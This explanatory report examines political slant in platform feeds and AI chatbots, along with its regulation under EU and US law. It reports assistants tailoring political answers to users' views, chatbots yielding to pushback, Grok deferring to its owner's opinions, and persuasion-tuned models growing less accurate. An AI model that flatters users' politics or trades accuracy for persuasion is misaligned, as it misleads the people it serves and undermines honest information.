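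On average, 34% of an AI tool's links to journalism went to the news brand it linked to most, according to Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). Giving more links does not guarantee more variety. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), ChatGPT gave 14.7 sources per answer, about twice as many as Gemini, Perplexity or Microsoft's Copilot, but its sources were also the most concentrated on the same websites.

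*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found a similar pattern in international data on answers that people had requested from several companies' models. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news links from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. The cited outlets leaned clearly left, and this did not significantly affect which answers users preferred. As with Google's news results, a count of sources cannot distinguish a preference for left-leaning outlets from a preference for large, established newsrooms.

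### Errors in AI news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers. Almost half had at least one significant problem, a third had serious problems with sourcing, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated information.

Models have improved a lot since then, but newer tests still find errors. In August 2026 the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that several models repeated false claims even after Full Fact had published corrections. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) described a more favourable test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries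 above search results did worse.

Errors shift a reader's politics only if they keep helping the same side. Outsiders can try to cause this by supplying the sources that AI models use. *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had found chatbots passing on material from Russian state media under EU sanctions.

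### How xAI changed Grok's answers

The best-documented case of an owner deliberately tuning an AI model's politics is Grok. The main tool was the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded these changes:

| Date in 2025 | Instruction | xAI's explanation |
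|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | An employee acted alone, and xAI reversed the change |
| May | Give a set reply about "white genocide" in South Africa | An "unauthorized modification" |
| Early July | Treat viewpoints from the media as biased, and do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Part of what Musk called a significant improvement |
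| Mid-July | Answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | Grok 4 had searched for Musk's views before answering |

Days after the early July change, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI deleted them and took the chatbot offline temporarily. The company had promised in May to publish its system prompts, which should let outsiders see such changes. But Willison noticed that the published versions had never included one of the lines xAI later blamed for the posts.

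For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), reporters at the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

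Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. New England Public Media (2025) reported that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns. The *Times* also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and it gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This is strong evidence that the instructions, and not only the training, shifted Grok's answers.

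### Grok and its rivals in 2026

Later tests mostly place Grok to the right of other models, though not always by much. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, scored −7.8 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), but its answers varied too widely for that score to count as a lean. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's election campaign. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five averaged +0.83.

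In a test reported just before the American midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the full counts. GPT named a major-party candidate 1,111 times and chose the Democrat in 97% of those answers. Grok named one 1,038 times and chose the Republican in 92%. Each model also refused more than 300 times.

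The models chose their own sources before answering. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That test changed two things at once, so it cannot show how much of Grok's preference came from its sources.

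Convovo queried the models through their developer interfaces, but ChatGPT and the Grok app refused to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. The test also forced the models to choose, so a model that leaned only 51 to 49 towards one party in every race could name that party every time.

Koch and Posztos used a classifier to compare the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. About nine in ten Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, but only about half of Democrats' did. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right, which differs from simple support for one party. Perhaps the model writes about politicians in the voice of their supporters. Republicans whose campaigns had received help from Musk's political fund got no detectable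 extra shift. The classifier cannot always tell describing a conservative position from endorsing it, so part of the difference may come from Grokipedia describing politicians' views more fully.

### The US government's order and the companies' own tests

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model's answers must put accuracy first and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

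The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that sells one model to everybody may find it simplest to change that model for everybody. The order names only ideologies that American conservatives oppose, such as critical race theory and diversity programmes, so a company that wants federal contracts has a clearer reason to remove left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Vice President JD Vance still warns that people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance seemed to make an exception for Musk, the one owner caught doing so.

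AI companies have published their own tests of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An LLM grades the answers for faults such as giving personal political opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias, though most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. In April 2025 Meta said that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as the previous version.

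Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and checks whether the model gives both the same quality of help. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also compares answers to politically opposed prompts, by how similar they are in sentiment and helpfulness. Four models took both tests:

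| Model | Anthropic's test | Consistency test, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 62.7% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 64.7% |

GPT-5 came last of the four models in one test and first in the other, so a company can truthfully report a good score without establishing whether its model is neutral. Newer releases don't always score better. In the consistency test, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 67.5% and the later Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4%.

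### Do assistants adapt political answers to the user?

The companies' tests mostly vary the slant of a single question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) instead varied the user's political position. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, a user revealed a position over several messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it set out both sides fairly.

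The table shows the results for abortion. Positions run from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the last column gives the averages for the groups of users who got the least and most permissive answers.

| System | Refusals | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
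| Claude | 92% | too few answers for most groups |
| Gemma (Google) | 100% | none |

GPT told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude gave a view in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% to everyone else. The evidence is strongest for GPT, because the other systems' averages come from the few answers in which they took a side.

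On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and non-sceptics nearly the same answers. Grok moved towards the sceptics' view when answering them, and sided with them outright in about a quarter of those answers. However, Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) reported on a study in which chatbots gave in when users pushed back. Timoneda's users may have put less pressure on the models, because they pressed for a direct answer without arguing for a particular one.

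Timoneda also compared saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 with conversations with Grok 4.3 from that July. Grok 3 had agreed with both sides on abortion, giving strong liberals answers that averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but gave strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as neutral, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a test that reported one score per model would have missed most of the change. The comparison cannot show whether xAI intended the change.

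### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

Conversations with LLMs can shift political opinions more than most of the feed experiments described earlier did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a set position. A conversation moved participants 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. On a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, the most persuasive combination of methods moved people about 16 points on average, and about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

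Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions increased it by up to 27%, with an instruction to supply many facts working best. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to supply many facts, the share of its claims that passed a fact-check fell from 78% to 62%. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of good evidence, so this drop does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones.

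*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations with AI models could change voters' support for real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. Models that could not use facts persuaded people much less. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

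A shift of 3.9 points on such a scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides, since most people can move that far and still prefer the same candidate. Participants had also agreed to talk with a model that argued for one side, whereas someone asking for the news may leave after one answer. Pew Research Center found that only 8% of Americans used chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), and most of those users wanted to know where the candidates stood on the issues.

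## What does the law allow and require?

European Union law lets a platform favour one political side, but requires it to explain its ranking and to reduce risks to elections. In the United States, the Constitution protects many of a platform's choices about what to show, so the government has less power to regulate them. Unlike EU and US law, China's rules for recommendation algorithms prescribe a political slant.

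### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the first 19 "very large" platforms and search engines in August 2023. A service counts as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month. The Act's lead negotiator explained in CSIS's *EU’s Perspective on Digital Regulations* that a platform is not liable for what people post, but it is responsible for how it uses their posts.

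Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, they must name the most significant criteria and explain why some count more than others. If they offer several feeds, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the screen where the ranking appears.

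*Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the duty to publish parameters does not apply to search engines or cover every parameter. A platform could probably mention predicted replies without publishing their weight. It might also argue that a small political bonus was not a main parameter.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means processing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed meets this requirement, but the version without profiling does not have to be the default or politically neutral. For example, boosting one party's posts equally for all users would not involve profiling.

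Articles 34 and 35 come closest to regulating slant. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, a very large service must assess the "systemic risks" it creates. These include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The company must consider how its recommender system contributes to these risks, and whether outsiders could manipulate the service, as the organisers of the Romanian campaign did. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which may include changing the recommender system.

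The company assesses itself, but it must also pay independent auditors to check its compliance each year. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the results in three recent elections sobering. EFF, a digital rights group, says TikTok's risk report had eight pages on elections and civic discourse.

Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data. Regulators can require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can get internal data to study systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A wider group, including non-profit organisations, can get data already public on the platform.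 Two such organisations in Berlin sued X for data on the February 2025 German election, and a court initially ruled in their favour, according to Brussels Signal's *Berlin NGOs sue Musk’s X over German election data access* (2025).

### Would a declared tilt break EU law?

If a very large platform announced that it ranked right-leaning posts higher because its owner supported the right, the tilt itself would probably be lawful. Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, an analysis by one of the organisations that sued X, finds no explicit duty in the DSA to be non-partisan or politically balanced. The announcement would also help the company comply with Article 27 and make it harder to argue that the company had deceived its users, which Article 25 forbids.

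The company would still have to assess the tilt under Article 34 and limit any harm to elections. Democracy Reporting International argues that persistent bias could be a systemic risk if it fostered polarisation or radicalisation, especially among users who had shown no political preference. That would be hard to prove, since most feed experiments found little or no effect on opinions. But the Act also covers "foreseeable" effects, so the Commission might not have to prove that votes had already changed. Any remedy would have to consider freedom of expression. The Commission has not yet decided such a case.

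Article 17 of the Act requires a platform that demotes a post as illegal or contrary to its terms to give the affected user its reasons. Systematically demoting certain politicians without telling them could therefore be a breach. The Act does not require platforms to tell users when they boost a rival's post, so a platform could avoid sending notices by boosting one side instead of demoting the other. If every post leans either left or right, adding 0.10 to each right-leaning post's score produces the same order as taking 0.10 off each left-leaning post's score.

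A hidden tilt carries more legal risk. In *Examination of X (formerly Twitter) practices in relation to EU law*, EU commissioners Virkkunen and McGrath (2025) wrote that Musk was free to express opinions but that the DSA regulates how a platform's design amplifies individual views. They said the inquiry into X covered the concern that it boosted accounts with blue checkmarks without telling users, leaving them unable to judge properly why they were seeing a post.

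The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) set a higher standard for elections, but they are only recommendations. They advise platforms to test their recommender systems for bias, design them with media diversity in mind, and show that their moderation does not affect the equality of candidates.

News publishers have firmer protection. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required very large platforms to give a media company reasons, and 24 hours to reply, before restricting the visibility of its content under their terms, according to a European Commission answer to the European Parliament. Germany's State Media Treaty forbids influential platforms from systematically discriminating against journalistic content, for example by departing from their published ranking criteria without good reason. Neither law gives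 candidates a right to equal reach.

### How the EU has enforced the Act

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. In January 2025, a Commission spokesman said that nothing prohibited Musk's upcoming livestream with Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right German party AfD, and that the question was how much X would boost it (Eunews, 2025). The Commission then asked X for internal documents about its algorithms (O'Carroll, 2025).

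On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. No part of the fine was for political ranking. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* gives the breakdown:

- €45 million for blue checkmarks that misled users about whether X had verified an account
- €40 million for failing to give researchers the access to data that the law requires
- €35 million for an inadequate public archive of advertisements

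Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, complained in *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy* (2025) that the Commission had avoided the main issue. She argues that X systematically amplifies the far right as part of an American political strategy. Most audits of X have found a tilt to the right, but they do not show that anyone intended it.

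In January 2026 the European Commission extended its inquiry into X's recommender system (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The inquiry now covers X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, so it could find a breach without proving that anyone had tilted the feed. A separate investigation, opened the same day, concerns the Grok chatbot and sexualised images.

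On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct two of the faults behind the fine, in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. X promised to process researchers' applications faster, give them public data free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting it automatically. In *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its auditing measures. X has six months to carry out the plan, which does not require it to change its ranking.

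The preliminary finding against TikTok's feed in November 2026 concerned the effect of its ranking on mental health. The European Commission objected to how TikTok had assessed and tried to reduce the risks of repeatedly showing people similar videos. The Commission could use the same articles against a feed that repeatedly showed people one party's videos, but it would have to identify a risk to elections or public debate.

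### The French criminal inquiry

Prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal inquiry into X's algorithm in January 2025, after a complaint by Éric Bothorel, a centrist member of parliament. He objected to a narrowing range of voices on X, unexplained changes to its algorithm and Musk's personal interventions. In July 2025 the prosecutors asked the gendarmerie to investigate two suspected offences: distorting the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from it, both as part of an organised group.

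French prosecutors normally use these offences against hackers. Here they would have to persuade a court that a company can unlawfully distort its own system, which is a much less familiar argument. They would also need evidence of what particular people did and intended, whereas the Commission can fine a company for a poor risk assessment.

X called the inquiry politically motivated and refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm and data on users' posts. It said that the experts who would examine them included David Chavalarias, who co-wrote the 2023 Twitter audit described earlier and had campaigned for people to leave X. By February 2026, when investigators searched X's Paris office, the inquiry had expanded to include Grok's sexualised images and Holocaust denial. The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews in April. The accusation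 that X manipulated its algorithm remains unproved.

### Ranking as protected speech in the United States

The First Amendment restrains the government, so a platform does not violate it by favouring a party. A state might violate it by ordering the platform to stop. The Supreme Court considered this issue in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024.

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021, after the large platforms suspended Donald Trump. Florida's law limited platforms' ability to ban candidates or use algorithms to promote or hide posts by or about them. Texas prohibited the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld the Texas law.

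All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages and online marketplaces. A five-justice majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. This holds even if the platform accepts most posts. Texas could not interfere with that expression to "advance its own vision of ideological balance".

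On this reasoning, an American state could not prohibit a feed merely because it favoured one party. But the majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform expresses anything when its algorithm simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, argued that the Court knew too little about how the platforms worked and that the majority's discussion of their feeds was not binding.

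Most feeds fall between a newspaper and a system that only predicts clicks. X's model learns from behaviour, but people at X choose the weights and the rules for removing spam and gore. A court would have to decide whether giving a reply ten times the weight of a like expresses a view about what is worth reading. Adding a bonus for conservative posts would make a feed more clearly expressive, so a deliberate political tilt might have stronger protection than one that arose by accident from maximising clicks.

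Treating ranking as speech can also remove some of a platform's legal protection. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. A federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. It concluded that Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts, did not bar the claim.

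### American regulators and alleged bias

American regulators have tried to apply laws on other subjects to complaints about bias. Republicans told the Federal Election Commission that Twitter's blocking of the Hunter Biden laptop story was an illegal contribution to Joe Biden's campaign. The commission dismissed the complaint in 2021 after accepting that Twitter had acted for commercial reasons.

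The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has taken up the issue since Trump returned to office. In February 2025 it invited the public to report platforms that had restricted people because of their opinions or affiliations. A year later its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about reports that Apple News promoted left-leaning outlets and suppressed conservative ones. Those reports included the Media Research Center's study of featured stories, described earlier.

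Ferguson accepted that the FTC cannot tell Apple which politics its news selection should reflect. He argued instead that Apple might be deceiving its customers if the selection contradicted its terms of service or their reasonable expectations. It would be an ordinary consumer protection case if Apple had promised to ignore politics and then secretly excluded conservative outlets. "Reasonable expectations" is a much vaguer standard, and a regulator could claim that readers expect balance from almost any news service. Apple's editors also choose its top stories by hand, and *Moody* protects that kind of choice most clearly.

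The main objection to such letters is that they are themselves a form of government control over political slant. Apple depends on the same administration for decisions on tariffs and competition law, so it has a reason to add conservative outlets even if it would win in court. The FTC also cannot act as a neutral referee, since Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

American courts provide some protection against this pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. A letter that only urges a company to review its practices may not count as coercion. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had criticised X, finding that the demand was probably retaliation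 for the group's reporting. The government has more freedom when it is a customer, as it is under Trump's order on the AI models that federal agencies buy.

### Should platforms have to be neutral?

Supporters of a neutrality duty argue that a dominant platform has more power than a newspaper. Readers who dislike a newspaper's politics can easily buy another, while X's users may never notice a tilt, and those who leave lose their followers. Broadcasting law offers a precedent. Britain requires broadcasters to report news with due impartiality, and from 1949 to 1987 the American Fairness Doctrine required stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The Supreme Court upheld that doctrine partly because radio frequencies were scarce. There is no similar limit on the number of websites, although few platforms have hundreds of millions of users.

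Opponents reply that media owners have always taken sides. Castro and del Castillo quote a Vanderbilt University academic who compares Musk's political endorsements with the support that *The Economist* and the *Guardian* gave Kamala Harris. The comparison works well for Musk's own posts but is weaker for ranking, because readers can see an endorsement and may not be able to see a change in ranking.

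A more practical objection is that a regulator would have to choose a baseline. The same feed can lean left by one baseline and right by another, so a regulator could order a change in either direction. Equal rules can also produce unequal results. In the study of Twitter suspensions, equal numbers of suspensions would have required different standards for the two sides. A strict ban on viewpoint discrimination, like the one in Texas, could prevent a platform from demoting praise of terrorism unless it demoted criticism of terrorism too.

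Officials who enforce neutrality may also have political preferences. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee (2025) attack the DSA as a censorship law. They cite a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, sent Musk in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X. Breton warned Musk about the duty to limit harmful content. Writing to a platform's owner about an interview with a candidate invites suspicion, but so does the FTC chairman's letter to Apple about featuring too few conservative articles.

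If the law required platforms to disclose any political adjustment to their rankings, regulators would not need to decide what a balanced feed looks like. They could punish a false statement about the ranking without punishing the opinion behind it. American courts could still object to such a requirement. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. In the EU, where Article 27 of the Digital Services Act already requires some disclosure, the harder problem is checking whether companies' disclosures are true.

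## Can users and outside researchers control or check the ranking?

Outsiders can check a platform's account of its ranking by reading its code or by recording what it shows people. Neither method would reliably catch a small or carefully targeted tilt. Users can avoid some tilts by choosing a chronological feed, or one ranked by a third party, but many stay with the default.

### What published code leaves out

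X's January 2026 release did not include the production weights, the training data or the live model. In May, X supplied a "mini" model, which is not the one that ranks real feeds. Aras found that the May version also lacked a helper module that 16 files depended on, so part of the code would not compile. X released the production weights in August.

The missing model matters most because it can now contain a preference that doesn't appear in the code, as Gregor Wiedemann pointed out in an expert opinion for the Science Media Center, which Leibniz-HBI republished. Suppose an older system multiplied the predicted reply rate for one party's posts by 1.2. Anyone who read that line of code could object to it. If engineers deleted the line and trained the model on data in which that party's supporters counted twice, the model might predict a 12% chance of a reply where it used to predict 10%,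 which has the same effect. The published formula would look neutral, and the preference would be spread across a huge set of trained numbers, none of which represents a party.

Researchers could look for such a preference by running the live model on pairs of posts that differ only in their politics and comparing the scores. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, propose a similar test for whether paying for a blue checkmark raises a post's score. They studied X's older code, last updated in September 2025, not the 2026 release. They traced each decision back from the finished feed through about 615,000 lines of code and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that X had not published.

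All 30 ranking weights in that code were set to zero because the system loads the real values while it runs. It can also load different values for different groups of users, so a company using this design could tilt one group's feed for a week without changing the code.

Published code can also mislead people who read it too quickly. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings in leftover 2023 code that the newer feed never used. They also found that Grok could label each post as left, right or neutral. X's engineers noted beside the label that it was only for statistics, and nothing in the public code used it for ranking. But the system could record how many posts of each kind it had shown to each user. This recording was off by default, but outsiders cannot tell whether X turned it on or what its unpublished software does with the counts.

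A label's name is weak evidence of its purpose. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta's AI agent Muse, whose files somebody posted online. Muse had a "safety blocklist" of websites that included the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

### Which tilts could an outsider detect?

Recording users' feeds avoids these problems because it tests the live system. But feeds vary so much from person to person that a small tilt is hard to distinguish from chance.

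Suppose researchers suspect that a platform began favouring the right on a certain day. They compare the share of right-leaning posts in one group of accounts before that day with the share in a similar group afterwards. A common rule of thumb gives the number of accounts they need:

accounts per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ tilt)²

The 16 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt at the usual 5% significance level. If the share varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the results are:

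| Tilt (percentage points) | Accounts per group | Accounts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

Researchers need four times as many accounts to detect a tilt half as large. Collecting more posts from each account helps much less, because most of the variation is between accounts.

Audits differ widely in size. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts, Ye and colleagues used four groups of 30 on X, and *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) used 100,000. With the variation assumed here, an audit with two groups of 30 could reliably detect a gap as small as about 7 points, and one with two groups of 50,000 a gap of about 0.2. According to *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), researchers with too small a sample may miss important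 systematic errors, so a small audit that finds no tilt is weak evidence that none exists.

Comparing each account's algorithmic feed with its own chronological feed takes fewer accounts. If the gap between the two feeds varies by only 5 points from one account to the next, about 200 accounts are enough to detect an average gap of 1 point. But ordinary ranking by engagement could produce that gap, so the comparison cannot show that anyone added a tilt.

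A newspaper could use a few dozen volunteers to detect a large tilt that affects everybody. Detecting a uniform tilt of 1 point takes a well-funded audit or the platform's own data.

A targeted tilt is even harder to detect. Suppose a platform shifts the feeds of only 5% of its users by 20 points. The average moves by 1 point, so researchers who sample users at random need about 3,200 accounts. If they knew whom the platform had targeted, they would need only around ten. But the platform might target users it guesses are undecided, and sock puppets with a few weeks of invented history may never be among them. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) adds that most platforms prohibit sock puppets, and that a platform may be able to recognise them and treat them differently. A platform that wanted to hide a tilt could show suspected auditors an ordinary feed.

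If a tilt lasted only for the three days before a vote, researchers would have no time to set up an audit. They would need enough accounts already running, because a feed can't be recorded afterwards. The news also changes quickly just before a vote, so one party's share of posts may jump without any tilt. The platform's records could show what happened, and EU law gives approved researchers a way to request internal data, but they would probably get it long after the votes were counted.

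### The chronological feed and other settings

Users who distrust a ranking can often turn it off and see posts in chronological order. A chronological feed is also the easiest kind to check, because users can open the profiles of the accounts they follow and see whether any posts are missing from the feed.

According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered the survey in August, reports that preference for chronological feeds is strongly linked to age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%.

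People may not use the feed they tell pollsters they prefer. At the start of the 2023 experiment on X, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that X shows this feed by default and some users don't know they can switch.

Australia's government plans to make algorithmic sorting opt-in rather than the default. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that Meta and other companies have long replied that users say they prefer chronological feeds but engage less when they get them. On Facebook in 2020, people with a chronological feed did spend about a fifth less time. But engagement figures cannot show whether people spend less time on a feed because it is duller or because it wastes less of their time.

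A chronological feed is not neutral either, since it favours frequent posters and keeps any slant in the list of accounts a user follows.

Other settings adjust the ranking without turning it off. Google's Preferred Sources lets people pick news outlets they want to see more often among its top stories, and publishers now put "Add us on Google" buttons on their articles. Social networks let users mute words or mark posts "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute called such negative feedback better than nothing but said more explicit controls would be far better. Stanford HAI reported a mismatch between X's feed and users' stated values, which supports the case for more explicit controls.

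Many people try to manage their feeds. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* covers a consultancy's survey in which 94% of regular users said they had taken some action, though this may include steps as small as muting one account. The platform still decides how much each setting counts, and users cannot easily check this.

### Custom feeds and middleware

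Bluesky, a social network with about 45 million users, lets anyone build a feed and offer it to others. The creator sets a rule, such as "all posts with this hashtag" or "all posts from these news outlets". Software run outside Bluesky applies the rule to the network's public posts, and the Bluesky app displays the result. Users can subscribe to several feeds and switch between them.

Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* and interviewed 26 people who build feeds or the tools for making them. Roughly 39,000 feeds had no subscribers. Among the others, the median feed had three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. The researchers counted likes as subscriptions because Bluesky's public data do not show who reads a feed, so the real audiences may be larger.

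Most of the feeds match keywords. Their creators are mostly unpaid hobbyists who lack Bluesky's detailed data on users' behaviour. Some still do serious editorial work. One of the most popular feeds in the study carries only news organisations that its creator has vetted, and advertisements cover its costs.

Zhou and colleagues consider Bluesky's feeds the first large-scale example of middleware, meaning independent services that rank or moderate posts for a platform's users. Supporters imagine people choosing a ranking from a civil rights group, a newspaper they trust or a company that caters to families. An owner or government that wanted to tilt everyone's feed would then have to influence many services instead of one.

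Running such a service costs money, and it is unclear who would pay. Users would also have to trust more companies with their data, and many may not want to choose. Most large platforms do not let outside services supply a feed, so researchers have used browser extensions. The extension that Stray and colleagues built started from the top 30 to 50 items that Facebook, Reddit or X had already selected, and it could not change the mobile apps, where most people read.

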